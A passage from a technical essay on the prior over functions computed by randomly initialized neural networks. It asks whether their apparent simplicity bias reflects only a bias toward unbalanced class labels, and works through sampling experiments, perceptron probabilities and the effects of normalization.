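The theorem covers only infinitely wide networks. In random networks with n = 7 and 64 units per layer, Mingard and colleagues saw the same trend as they added layers, up to eight. They also applied 100,000 random versions of a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, to 100 standard test images and again found lopsided outputs.

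Hidden layers also strengthen the preference for individual low-entropy functions by letting the network compute more functions. With 64 hidden units, a network can compute all 2^128 functions of seven bits, including vast numbers of balanced ones that a perceptron cannot compute. Even if the distribution of t stayed the same, the average balanced function would become far less likely.

### Inputs centered on zero

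The uniform law depends on writing the input bits as 0 and 1. If they are −1 and +1, every input x has an opposite −x, and a perceptron without a threshold term always gives x and −x different labels. Exactly half of the inputs get the label 1, so t = 2^(n−1) in every draw and the entropy is always 1. Entropy bias is therefore impossible, although some of these balanced functions are still much more likely than others.

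Mingard and colleagues call this the only exception they found and attribute it to the symmetry of that network. The exception is fragile, because adding a threshold term or a single ReLU layer breaks the symmetry. The ReLU layer's correlation map takes opposite inputs from ρ = −1 to ρ = 0, so they get the same label half the time.

Entropy bias is common but not universal in random networks, and the exception extends beyond perceptrons. The tanh function, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU that runs from −1 to 1, gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. A tanh network without threshold terms therefore labels exactly half of these inputs 1, whatever its depth. If its weights are also large, it loses its bias toward simple functions as layers are added.

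### Initial guessing bias

In separate work on practical classification, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) reached similar conclusions. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, they studied what share of a data set an untrained network assigns to each class. In one demonstration, they gave pictures of cats and dogs to small random convolutional networks. With tanh units and average pooling, which averages the signals of neighboring units, most of the networks split the pictures about evenly. With ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest signal in each group of units, most of them assigned nearly all the pictures to one class. The favored class varied from one random draw to the next.

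The theory compares two kinds of variation. In one random network, an output unit has some average value over all the inputs, and its values for individual inputs scatter around that average. Let γ be the variance of the average across random networks, divided by the variance across inputs within a network. When γ is large, the average usually lies so far from the decision boundary that almost all inputs fall on the same side of it. For two classes and very wide networks, the share of inputs assigned to a given class is

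G = Φ(√γ · z)

where z is a random number from the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability that such a number is below z. For γ near 0, G is always close to one half. At γ = 1 it is uniform between 0 and 1, and for larger γ it piles up at both ends.

Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Bias Meets Trainability* that, for uncorrelated inputs, γ and the correlation c between a network's outputs for two inputs determine each other through c = γ/(1 + γ). Every class balance is therefore equally likely when c = 1/2, which corresponds to γ = 1.

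This also helps explain the uniform law. Each 0/1 bit equals one half plus or minus one half. The "one half" parts add the same amount, ½(w₁ + … + wₙ), to every input's sum, and the "plus or minus" parts make the sums vary between inputs. For independent weights with equal variance, the two contributions have the same variance on average, so γ = 1 and the formula predicts a uniform t. The uniform law therefore results largely from using inputs that are not centered on zero.

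For uncorrelated inputs, the correlations in the table above correspond to γ = 0.47, 0.98 and 1.53 after one, two and three ReLU layers. About 6, 19 and 30 percent of random networks with these depths give at least 90 percent of inputs the same label, and 57 percent do with eight layers. With two hidden layers, the distribution of t is almost uniform, as it is for the perceptron on 0/1 inputs.

Francazi and colleagues also proved which activation functions cause the imbalance. In a network with one very wide hidden layer, no threshold terms and random inputs centered on zero, the imbalance is absent exactly when each hidden unit's output averages to zero over the inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not because its outputs are never negative. Subtracting a suitable constant from the ReLU function can remove the imbalance.

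Three changes to a ReLU network provably push γ to infinity, so that all inputs fall into one class: shifting the inputs ever further from zero, taking the maximum over ever larger groups of units, and adding ever more layers. Unlike the other two, adding layers can only amplify an existing imbalance. The proofs assume inputs without any structure, but in experiments real images made the imbalance stronger because they resemble each other.

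### What happens to the imbalance in training

A network that initially assigns every input to one class must learn to spread its predictions across classes to do well on balanced data. Francazi and colleagues show that with N classes of equal size, accuracy can't exceed 1 − (G_max − 1/N), where G_max is the share of inputs that the network assigns to its most common class. With two classes, a network that assigns every input to one of them is therefore at most 50 percent accurate. In their experiments, networks that started with a stronger imbalance took longer to improve.

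Bassi and colleagues concluded instead that the most trainable random networks are heavily biased toward one class. A deep network is easiest to train when the error signals that adjust its weights neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the layers. They proved that in very wide networks without normalization layers, this happens at weight scales where the outputs for different inputs become almost perfectly correlated with each other as depth increases. They also trained 100-layer tanh networks to sort pictures of clothing into two groups. The networks that started out most imbalanced learned fastest and lost the imbalance early on, while those that started out balanced did poorly. The balanced networks also had exploding error signals, so their poor results don't show that balance itself is harmful.

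These experiments support the argument that training quickly moves networks away from constant functions, so the large share of the prior these functions occupy need not prevent learning. However, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found that two loss functions designed to tolerate mislabeled examples can fail to guide training when the network initially favors some classes over others.

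### Normalization layers

Batch normalization subtracts the average of each unit's signal over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Mingard and colleagues suggested that this makes constant functions rarer, citing *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (Luther and Seung, 2019). Luther and Seung showed that in deep random ReLU networks, a unit's signal varies less and less from one input to another in the later layers, even when its overall variance stays constant. Batch normalization eliminates this decay.

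Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that batch normalization's effect on class balance in wide ReLU networks depends on its position in the network. They also analyzed layer normalization, which averages over all the units in a layer for one input instead of over inputs for one unit.

| Placement | Class balance of the random network |
|---|---|
| Batch normalization before ReLU | Moderately uneven, and no worse with depth |
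| Layer normalization before ReLU | Increasingly uneven with depth |
| Either one after ReLU | Close to even |

Batch normalization after the ReLU makes each unit's average output zero, which is the condition for balance in a network with one hidden layer. If batch normalization comes before the ReLU, the ReLU makes the averages positive again. The next layer's normalization removes them, so the imbalance never exceeds about what one hidden layer produces. Layer normalization subtracts almost nothing in a wide random network, because the units' averages cancel out across the layer. It only rescales the signals, which does not change their correlations.

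Engineers commonly put batch normalization before the ReLU. There it keeps deep networks from drifting toward constant functions, so constant outputs become rarer, but it leaves a moderate preference for functions with unbalanced classes. Batch normalization removes the bias toward low entropy only when placed after the ReLU, which is less common.

Francazi and colleagues trained a nine-layer network to sort photographs into ten classes. When they moved batch normalization from before the ReLUs to after them, the untrained network's predictions were spread more evenly across the classes, and the network learned faster. A network can therefore do well on a balanced task with little of the preference for lopsided functions that the theorems describe, so something else must explain why it learns.

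### Networks with thousands of possible outputs

The imbalance also occurs in untrained transformers, the networks that language models use to predict the next word fragment, or token. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 random sequences to untrained models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. One model, built like GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, ranked the same token first for 10.2 percent of the sequences. If all tokens were equally likely, each would rank first about 0.002 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the imbalance to hidden units whose responses are not symmetric around zero, which pull the internal signals for different sequences toward a common direction. The attention layers, which mix information from different positions in a sequence, strengthen the effect.

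The preference is reportedly consistent across designs, but its strength varies widely. In a small model built like LLaMA-2, no token ranked first for more than 0.09 percent of the sequences, probably because LLaMA-2's hidden units multiply two signals, so their outputs average nearly zero.

### Functions with the same class balance

These results establish that the entropy bias is real, has identifiable causes, and grows with depth in ReLU networks without suitable normalization. None of the theorems determines how the probability of a given t is divided among the functions in F_t. In the perceptron, the signs of the weights make t uniformly distributed whatever the weights' magnitudes are. The magnitudes then determine which function with that t the network computes, and the theorem does not restrict how the magnitudes are distributed.

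With three inputs, six functions have t = 3. Three have the form "x₁ or x₂, but not x₃", and the other three have the form "x₃, but not both x₁ and x₂". All six need two connectives. If the weights come from a uniform distribution on a centered cube, each function has a probability of 1/48, or 2.1 percent, the same as under an entropy-only prior. If they come from independent bell curves, each function of the first form has a probability of 2.7 percent and each of the second form 1.5 percent. The total for t = 3 is 1/8 in both cases, as the theorem requires.

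For infinitely wide networks, the formula for the probability that two inputs get the same label rules out a prior that depends only on entropy. Such a prior would give every pair of inputs the same probability of agreeing, but the formula gives a higher probability to pairs whose outputs have a higher correlation. The formula covers only two inputs at a time, while the probability of a complete function on seven bits depends on the signs of 128 correlated outputs. No general formula exists for that probability, so researchers estimate it by sampling random networks.

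## Sampling experiments that let class balance vary

The debate began in 2018, when Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and counted how often each function appeared. They and most of the researchers who repeated the experiment let class balance vary freely. The results clearly show that some functions are vastly more probable than others and that the probable ones are simple, but a prior that depends only on class balance would have produced much the same plots.

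### The 2018 experiment

One plot ranks the functions from most to least frequent. The largest sample contained 10^10 draws, and samples from other weight distributions contained 10^7. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, in which the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r:

P(r) = 1 / (ln(N_O) · r)

Here N_O = 2^128 is the number of functions, and the factor ln(N_O), about 88.7, makes the probabilities add up to roughly 1. The formula fits the data closely even though it has no adjustable parameters. If the law also holds for functions too rare to sample, P(f) ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights hardly changed the curve.

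A second plot, from 10^8 draws, shows P(f) against Lempel-Ziv complexity, K_LZ. Every high-probability function had a low K_LZ, and the highest probability at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as K_LZ rose. The plot omits functions that appeared only once, because their true probability may be far lower than the estimated 10^−8.

Valle Pérez and colleagues don't list the most frequent functions or give their class balance. The two constant functions, with t = 0 and t = 128, are almost certainly the most frequent. Mingard and colleagues later proved that a random ReLU network without threshold terms has a probability of at least 1/128 of outputting 0 on all inputs, and sizable threshold terms make constant outputs even more common.

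*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) still cites this experiment as support for a prior skewed toward "simple (structured, compressible, low-complexity) predictors". A table with a few ones in random places would count as compressible and low-complexity, but not as structured.

### Repeats with other networks

In 2019 Mingard and colleagues took 10^8 draws from each of several systems with seven inputs. They used perceptrons with and without a threshold term, and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which can compute every function. Probability again fell as K_LZ rose, and the rank plots again followed power laws at higher ranks:

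| Network | Probability at rank r falls as | Functions it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron without a threshold term | r^−0.81 | about 4 × 10^8, estimated from the fit |
| Perceptron with a threshold term | r^−0.85 | 8.4 × 10^9 |
| 64 hidden units | r^−1 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

For the perceptron with a threshold term, extrapolating the fitted line until the probabilities added up to 1 gave an estimate of the number of functions that was 91 percent of the known number. This is some reason to trust such extrapolations, at least for a system this small.

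The perceptron's rank plots were nearly indistinguishable whether its weights were drawn from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. Mingard and colleagues suggested that class balance mainly determines these plots, since it has the same distribution in both cases. If they are right, we can learn little from a rank plot about anything other than class balance.

Probability fell more steeply with complexity in the 64-unit network than in the perceptron. Mingard and colleagues estimate the slope a in the simplicity-bias bound as roughly log₂(N_O) divided by the highest complexity the system can produce, where N_O is the number of functions it can produce. log₂(N_O) is about 29 for the perceptron without a threshold term and 128 for the network. If the most complex functions of the two systems are about equally complex, the network's slope should be more than four times as steep. This argument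 uses only the number of functions, so the steeper slope is not evidence that the hidden layer adds a preference for patterns.

In 2023 Mingard and colleagues applied the same design to networks with ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. They also added up the probabilities of all functions with the same K_LZ. With weights of moderate size, each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability, because the number of functions grew with complexity about as fast as the probability of each fell. This result is also ambiguous, because the typical complexity of a table rises with t up to t = 64, so an entropy-only prior with a suitable distribution of t could also produce nearly equal totals.

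In the 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues gave random convolutional networks 100 test images from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) and counted how many each network labeled 1. They varied the threshold terms and, for CIFAR-10, whether the pixel values were centered on zero. If each label were a fair coin flip, this count, t, would lie between 35 and 65 for 99.8 percent of networks. The networks instead produced lopsided splits more often than that, as the Boolean systems had.

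These counts show that the imbalance also occurs with images, not only with seven-bit inputs, but they don't show which images received which label. Random networks tend to give similar images the same label, and photographs have much in common, so we can't tell from t alone whether the imbalance is a basic preference or a side effect of treating similar inputs alike.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) criticizes the earlier studies of random weights for covering only fully connected ReLU networks with binary inputs or outputs, and for measuring simplicity only by compressibility. This criticism is fair for the main plots but a little too harsh overall, because Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried convolutional networks and other measures of complexity in 2018.

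### Two ways to get a low complexity score

A table can have a low K_LZ because it has a pattern, as the single-bit function's does, or because one value is much more common than the other. For example, one table has ones only at positions 20, 47, 61 and 100, counting from 0. These positions follow no rule, but the table splits into just six words read forward and five read backward, so its K_LZ is 7 × 5.5 = 38.5. A random balanced table has a K_LZ of roughly 145.

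The algorithm handles long runs of zeros very cheaply. Once a word has ended inside a run of zeros, the next word starts right after a 0 and can copy that 0 until the run is over. At most one word can therefore end inside each run, and at most one can end at each 1. A table with t ones has at most t + 1 runs of zeros, and one last word may run to the end of the table, which makes at most 2t + 2 words. For 128 digits,

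K_LZ ≤ 14 · (t + 1)

If zeros are the rarer digit, the same limit applies, with t as the number of zeros. Any table with four or fewer ones therefore scores at most 70, less than half a typical table's score, wherever the ones are.

Valle Pérez and colleagues note this overlap in their appendix. They also repeated the probability plot with four other measures and got similar results. One was entropy itself, and another was the size of a logical formula, which is small for lopsided functions because they need few clauses. The other two depend on how often nearby inputs get different labels. "Generalization complexity" is the share of input pairs one bit apart that have different labels, plus the same share for pairs two bits apart. The "critical sample ratio" is the share of inputs whose label differs from that of at least one input one bit away.

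| Function | Generalization complexity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AND of all seven bits | 0.03 | 6 percent |
| Single-bit function | 0.43 | 100 percent |
| Random balanced table | about 1.01 | about 99 percent |

Agreement among the five measures is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of Lempel-Ziv compression. It doesn't answer the objection about class balance, because lopsided functions are simple by all five. The single-bit function, by contrast, is maximally complex by the critical sample ratio, since flipping the relevant bit always changes the output.

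The 2018 paper's test on photographs has the same weakness. The researchers used a four-layer convolutional network to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, drew its weights 250 times, and used an approximation for very wide networks to estimate the probability of each resulting set of labels. Probability correlated closely with the critical sample ratio. But a network that gives nearly all the images the same label will also have a low ratio, because few images can have a neighbor with a different label.

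### A case where the plot was misleading

Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, found quantum neural networks in which the fall in probability with increasing complexity mostly reflected class balance. A quantum neural network encodes the input bits in a quantum state, transforms the state with adjustable operations, and measures it to obtain a label. Pointing set the operations at random and plotted each function's probability P(f) against its complexity K_LZ for four ways of encoding the input. One encoding produced no preference among functions. With the other three, probability fell as complexity rose, as it does in an ordinary network.

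Further experiments, including training, showed that two of these three encodings favored low entropy rather than low complexity. The networks did badly on simple, balanced targets such as 0101…, which ordinary networks learn well. Pointing calls a low-entropy preference "trivial" because such a network just predicts the more frequent label. One of the two encodings passes the input through a random transformation followed by a ReLU, like a hidden layer with random weights. The other also favored the parity function, which is balanced and has a high K_LZ, so low entropy does not fully explain its prior either.

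The third encoding did favor low complexity, but the network could no longer compute every function. For example, it could not compute the parity of three inputs. All three plots sloped downward, even though the priors behind them differed in the way that matters for learning.

### The same plots under an entropy-only prior

We can also calculate what an entropy-only prior would look like in these experiments. Suppose the all-zero input always gets the output 0, as in a perceptron without a threshold term, and t is uniform from 0 to 127. There are C(127, t) ways to place t ones among the other 127 inputs, so each function has the probability

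P(f) = 1 / (128 · C(127, t))

In 10^8 draws, each value of t comes up about 781,250 times, and these draws are spread evenly over the functions with that t:

| t | Number of functions | Average appearances of each | Highest possible K_LZ | Functions expected at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 781,250 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 127 | 6,152 | 28 | 127 |
| 2 | 8,001 | 98 | 42 | 8,001 |
| 3 | 333,375 | 2.3 | 56 | about 226,000 |
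| 4 | 1.0 × 10^7 | 0.08 | 70 | about 28,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 0.003 | 84 | about 1,200 |
| 6 | 5.2 × 10^9 | 0.0002 | 98 | about 60 |
| 7 | 8.9 × 10^10 | 0.00001 | 112 | about 3 |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 0.0000006 | 126 | 0.2 |

The numbers of functions and appearances are the same for 127 − t as for t. A plot of these functions' frequency against K_LZ would show a cloud of points that falls as complexity rises. The two most frequent functions would be at or near the bottom of the complexity scale, the next 254 would be slightly more complex, and so on. No function would be both frequent and complex. The plot would look like evidence that the prior favors structure, although it does not.

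The rank plot would also be similar. Functions with equal t have equal probability, so the curve would be a staircase, but the right-hand end of each step would lie close to the line 1/(64r), which is within 40 percent of the Zipf line that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted. The probabilities would span about 37 orders of magnitude, compared with their estimate of 39.

The steps do distinguish the two. Under an entropy-only prior, the probability would drop by a factor of 63 at rank 257, where t changes from 1 to 2 (or from 126 to 125), to about 45 times below the Zipf line. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe their fit as accurate, which is hard to reconcile with drops of that size. So functions with equal t probably had unequal probabilities in their network. But if the entropy-only prior is even roughly right, ranks this high belong mostly to near-constant functions. The smoothness may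 just mean that some inputs are more likely than others to be the one whose output differs from the rest, which is much weaker than a preference for functions like the single-bit one.

### Counting repeats

The last column of the table suggests a sharper test that needs no new experiment. Suppose a function appears λ times on average, where λ is much smaller than 1. The chance that it appears at least twice is then about λ²/2. With λ = 781,250/C(127, t), the expected number of functions that recur at a given t is

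C(127, t) · λ²/2 ≈ 3 × 10^11 / C(127, t)

This approximation is accurate from about t = 5 to, by symmetry, about t = 122. The expected number of repeats falls below 1 at t = 8, and over t = 9 to 118 combined it is about 0.04. If the prior depended only on class balance, about 24 out of 25 such experiments would therefore contain no repeated function in that range, even though 86 percent of the draws fall there. With 10^10 draws, as in the largest sample of 2018, the range with hardly any repeats narrows to between t = 13 and t = 114.

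The test does not depend on t being uniform. Most random ReLU networks produce balanced functions less often than a uniform t would, which would make repeats among those functions even rarer under an entropy-only prior. Even if all 10^8 draws had the same t, somewhere between 13 and 115, fewer than 0.03 functions would be expected to recur, and if that t were 64, the expected number would be about 2 × 10^−22. A single balanced function that appears twice is therefore enough to rule out every entropy-only prior, provided the network can compute all functions.

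That condition excludes perceptrons. Mingard and colleagues found many perceptron functions with t = 9, 16, 41 and 64 that appeared at least three times in 10^8 draws. But a perceptron without a threshold term can compute only about 4 × 10^8 functions of seven bits. Even if all of them had t = 64 and were equally likely, the 781,250 draws would produce more than 700 repeats. The functions are actually spread over 128 values of t, so the number of repeats at each would usually be much higher. An entropy-only prior would therefore also produce repeated balanced functions for a perceptron. Showing a further preference requires checking whether some functions appear much more often than others with the same t.

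The published accounts give no such breakdown for the networks that can compute every function. Mingard and colleagues sorted the repeated functions by t only for the perceptron, and their plot for the 64-unit network combines all values of t. Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against entropy and described the trend as similar to the one for K_LZ, without saying which functions recurred at high entropy. The downward trend is compatible with either hypothesis, because a few repeated functions at t = 64 would hardly change it, yet they would be enough to decide between the two. Anyone with the original samples could settle the question by listing the functions that appeared at least twice with t between 13 and 115.

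A positive result would show that some balanced functions get far more than an equal share of the probability, but one would still have to look at those functions to see whether they are simple. If they were all single-bit functions and their close relatives, the preference might be too narrow to help with most structured targets.

### Functions too rare to sample

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a sample of 10^8 draws contains repeats only of functions with probabilities of around 10^−8 or more. If Zipf's law holds for the 2018 network, about 1.1 million functions would appear at least twice, and together they would account for only about a sixth of the draws. The other draws would produce functions that appear only once, which the researchers removed from the plot. The average function has a probability of 3 × 10^−39, so any claim about typical functions is an extrapolation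 over some 30 orders of magnitude.

In the 2023 experiments, the tanh network's preference for simple functions became much weaker when the weights were very large. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But that gives each of them a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14, so a sample of 10^8 draws would almost certainly contain none of them.

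Rare functions can still matter for learning. A balanced function with a probability of 10^−9 has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 10^8 draws. But if the rest of the prior depended only on class balance, the network could learn it from about 30 evenly split training labels.

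## Sampling experiments that hold class balance fixed

Class balance cannot explain a difference in probability between two functions that map the same number of inputs, t, to 1. The most direct test of the objection is therefore to group randomly sampled functions by t and compare probabilities within each group. Mingard and colleagues did this in 2019 for the perceptron without a threshold term. They found large differences, and at t = 64 the simplest functions were by far the most probable. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a network that can compute every function.

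### Sorting a perceptron's functions by class balance

Mingard and colleagues sampled a seven-input perceptron with Gaussian weights 10^8 times. They plotted each function's probability against its rank for t = 47 and t = 64, and against its K_LZ for t = 9, 16, 41 and 64. The complexity plots leave out functions that appeared only once or twice.

Probabilities varied widely among functions with the same t. The spread was largest at t = 64, where functions with low K_LZ tended to be the most probable. The seven single-bit functions, one for each input bit, had the highest probabilities at t = 64. They were more probable than any function with t = 47, though much less probable than the near-constant functions.

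The trend is less clear at other values of t. The 2019 paper claims a preference for simple functions only "in some cases", and describes an overall trend only for the larger entropies. In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues wrote that the preference held at any given entropy, a stronger claim than the original description supports.

One reason for the difference is that some values of t leave little room for simple functions. If a function ignores one of its input bits, its inputs come in pairs with the same output, so t must be even. Every function with t = 9, 41 or 47 therefore depends on all seven bits. At t = 16 and t = 64, a function can ignore several bits and have a regular, repeating table. (The paper's example for t = 16 is the table 00010001…, but that table has t = 32, and this perceptron can't compute it. A correct example is 00001000 repeated 16 times, which returns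 1 when the last three bits are 100.)

For t below 3, all functions with the same t have exactly the same probability, because relabeling the input bits turns any one of them into any other. The same is true of the seven single-bit functions. Their K_LZ scores still differ because K_LZ depends on the order of the inputs. Some of the scatter in the plots therefore comes from the complexity measure, and the true relationship may be tighter than it looks.

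### The exact probability of a single-bit function

The perceptron copies its last input bit if the last weight is positive, the other weights are negative, and the sum of all the weights is positive. Mingard and colleagues calculated how often this happens when each weight is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The signs are right with probability 2^−n. The size of the last weight must then exceed the combined size of the others. If the last weight has size x, the other n − 1 sizes add up to less than x with probability x^(n−1)/(n−1)!, so

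P(f) = 2^−n ∫₀¹ x^(n−1)/(n−1)! dx = 2^−n / n!

For n = 5, the single-bit function has probability 1 in 3,840. Because t is uniformly distributed, all the balanced functions together have probability 1/32. Mingard and colleagues found 370 of them in 10^10 draws, which makes their average probability 1 in 11,840. The single-bit function is therefore 11,840/3,840 = 3.08 times as probable as the average balanced function. In their samples with Gaussian weights, the ratio is about 10.

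They describe 370 as a lower bound because a sample can miss rare functions, but it is the exact number. Each input can be paired with its opposite, in which every bit is flipped, and the weighted sums of the two inputs add up to s, the sum of all the weights. If the function is balanced, s must be positive and exactly one input in each pair must have a positive sum. Subtracting s/n from every weight then changes only the label of the all-ones input, whose sum becomes 0. The new weights add up to 0, so n − 1 of them determine the last one, and the signs of the subset sums of those n − 1 weights determine the whole function. The number of balanced functions with n inputs therefore equals the total number of functions that a perceptron with n − 1 inputs can compute. Mathematicians know these totals from other problems, and they are 370 for a perceptron with four inputs and 1,066,044 for one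 with six.

With the exact counts, one can extend the comparison to seven inputs. The figures for Gaussian weights below come from numerical integration.

| Inputs | Balanced functions the perceptron can compute | Single-bit function relative to the average, uniform weights | Same, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 370 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 1,066,044 | 212 | about 3,000 |

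The published ratios of 3.08 and 10 thus greatly understate the effect in the seven-input perceptron that Mingard and colleagues sampled. In 10^8 draws with Gaussian weights, each single-bit function should appear about 2,200 times and the average balanced function about 0.7 times. If all the balanced functions this perceptron can compute were equally likely, even the most frequent would probably appear fewer than ten times. The perceptron's prior therefore does not depend on t alone.

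### Where the extra preference comes from

For a given t, the sizes of the weights alone determine which function the perceptron computes. For balanced functions, the rule is simple. A balanced draw copies a single bit exactly when the largest weight is bigger, in absolute value, than all the others combined. How often that happens depends on how the sizes vary:

| Sizes of the seven weights | Share of balanced draws that copy one bit |
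|---|---|
| All within 10 percent of each other | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.14 percent |
| Gaussian | 2.0 percent |
| Spread over so many orders of magnitude that one almost always dominates | nearly 100 percent |

The distribution of t is exactly the same in all four cases, so the preference for single-bit functions has a different source from the preference for near-constant ones. Changing the weight distribution can completely remove the preference for single-bit functions. Consistent with this, the simple functions at t = 64 in Mingard and colleagues' samples were less probable with uniform weights than with Gaussian ones.

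When all the weights have similar sizes, the balanced functions are close to majority votes among the input bits, with some bits negated. Like copying a bit, a majority vote is easy to describe in words, but its logical formula needs many more connectives. The kind of simple function a perceptron favors therefore depends on its weight initialization.

### A perceptron that computes only balanced functions

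The perceptron with input bits of −1 and +1 and no threshold term is the exception to the bias toward low entropy. It computes only balanced functions, which makes it a natural control, because class balance can't explain any differences between them.

Mingard and colleagues sampled such a perceptron with five inputs and found that some functions were still much more probable than others. In a similar plot, whose caption gives the number of inputs as both five and six, probability again tended to fall as K_LZ rose.

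The perceptron copies a given bit when that bit's weight is positive and larger than the sum of the other weights' absolute values. With uniform weights, the probability of this is exactly 1/(2 · n!), or 1 in 240 for n = 5. If the last bit is fixed at +1, its weight acts as a threshold term for the other four bits, and the resulting four-bit function determines the rest of the table. The five-input perceptron can therefore compute 1,882 functions, as many as a four-input perceptron with a threshold term. With uniform weights, copying a given bit is 7.8 times as probable as the average function, and with Gaussian weights it is about 27 times as probable.

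If this perceptron also has a threshold term drawn from the same distribution as its weights, a constant function, with entropy 0, is exactly as likely as a single-bit function, with entropy 1. The network always outputs 1 if the threshold term is positive and larger than the sum of the weights' absolute values. It copies the last bit if the last weight is positive and larger than the sum of the absolute values of the threshold term and the other weights. By symmetry, these two events have the same probability.

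### Why simple functions may take up more weight space

Every function of the perceptron without a threshold term corresponds to a cone in weight space, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no label. Linear inequalities on the weights form the sides of the cone. Mingard and colleagues divide these inequalities into three types:

- conditions on the sign of one weight
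- comparisons between the sizes of two weights
- comparisons involving three or more weights, such as "the fourth is larger than the first two combined"

Mingard and colleagues argue that simple functions need simpler inequalities. If swapping two input bits leaves a function unchanged, no inequality can require one of the two weights to be larger than the other. The single-bit function treats all the bits it ignores alike, so it needs only sign conditions and one comparison involving all the weights. By contrast, they proved that, for every n, some function needs n − 2 comparisons of the third type. They also listed the inequalities by hand for t = 4 and t = 5. The inequalities seemed to vary more in number and complexity as t grew, which would fit the wider spread of probabilities near t = 64.

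The last step of the argument, that more complex conditions mean a smaller cone, is a conjecture, which they state for Gaussian weights. The three-input perceptron shows why it needs that restriction. Its six balanced functions are of two kinds:

| Function | Inequalities | Uniform weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy x₃ | w₁ < 0, w₂ < 0, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0 | 2.1 percent | 2.7 percent |
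| Majority of x₁, x₂ and "not x₃" | w₁ + w₃ < 0, w₂ + w₃ < 0, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0 | 2.1 percent | 1.5 percent |

With Gaussian weights, the single-bit function is nearly twice as likely as the majority function. With uniform weights, the two are equally likely. Both functions' cones have three sides, so the number of inequalities can't explain the difference under Gaussian weights, but the single-bit function's inequalities are simpler. Every cone in this system has at least n sides, and Mingard and colleagues conjecture that most functions need close to n inequalities.

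The size of a cone also depends on the angles between its sides. The constant-0 function and the single-bit function both need exactly n inequalities, but for n = 7 with Gaussian weights, the constant function has probability 1 in 128 and the single-bit function only about 1 in 45,500. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have to relate a function's simplicity to these angles.

### Which balanced functions to compare with

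The perceptron can compute only about a million of the 2.4 × 10^37 balanced tables on seven bits. The statement that single-bit functions are "more likely than other balanced functions" can therefore mean two very different things:

| Baseline | Single-bit function relative to an equal share, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|
| Balanced functions the perceptron can compute | about 3,000 times |
| All balanced tables | about 7 × 10^34 times |

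Nearly all of the second figure reflects what the perceptron can't compute. These limits help it learn because they rule out patternless tables. But a network with a wide enough hidden layer can represent every table, so only a bias among the functions the perceptron can compute could carry over to it. The smaller figure is therefore the relevant one for the dispute about class balance.

Even the smaller figure is limited, because it comes from comparing only structured functions. About 20 bits, plus a short description of the perceptron, are enough to identify any balanced function it can compute, while a typical balanced table takes about 124 bits. The comparison at t = 64 therefore ranks very simple functions against somewhat less simple ones and includes no typical balanced tables. It also leaves out some very simple functions, such as the XOR of two bits.

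The perceptron results show that something besides class balance affects which function a random network computes. But they don't show how a network that can compute every function divides its probability between structured and patternless functions, which is what matters most for learning.

### Networks with hidden layers

The Oxford group's later sampling experiments used networks that can compute every function, but the main plots in Mingard and colleagues' 2025 paper combine all values of t. Mingard and colleagues' 2023 preprint shows, in three separate plots, how the total probability is distributed over Lempel-Ziv complexity, entropy and the size of a logical formula. Separate plots don't show whether the simpler of two functions with the same entropy is more probable.

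The preprint does report one relevant observation about a balanced function, that the simple table 1001… never appeared in 10^8 draws with n = 5. There are about 601 million balanced tables on five bits. If every t were equally likely and all balanced tables shared their probability equally, each would appear about 0.005 times in such a sample. An entropy-only prior therefore predicts that this table would be absent. Its absence would also be unsurprising if it were 50 times as likely as the average balanced table, since it would still be missing from nearly four in five samples.

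For two inputs, one can calculate the answer exactly for an infinitely wide network. Without threshold terms, only the three inputs other than 00 can get the label 1, and the probability that their outputs have the signs s₁, s₂, s₃ (each +1 or −1) is

1/8 + (s₁s₂ arcsin ρ₁₂ + s₁s₃ arcsin ρ₁₃ + s₂s₃ arcsin ρ₂₃) / 4π

where the ρ's are the correlations between the outputs. With one hidden ReLU layer, the correlation is 0.318 between 01 and 10, and 0.755 between 11 and either of them. This gives:

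| Function | t | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 28.7 percent |
| One input but not the other (two functions) | 1 | 9.9 percent |
| AND | 1 | 1.4 percent |
| Copy one input (two functions) | 2 | 9.9 percent |
| XOR | 2 | 1.4 percent |
| OR | 3 | 28.7 percent |

This network can compute all eight functions that map 00 to 0, including XOR, so limits on what it can express don't explain the differences. At t = 2, copying an input is 6.8 times as likely as XOR. A second hidden layer reduces the ratio to 4.1. So the prior of a network with a hidden layer also depends on more than class balance, at least in this tiny case.

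The results for t = 1 show that low complexity does not fully explain the preference. All three functions with t = 1 need one connective, yet AND is 6.8 times less likely than the other two. AND, like XOR, requires the network to give the input 11 a label that neither 01 nor 10 has. The network seldom does this because 11 points in a direction halfway between those two inputs.

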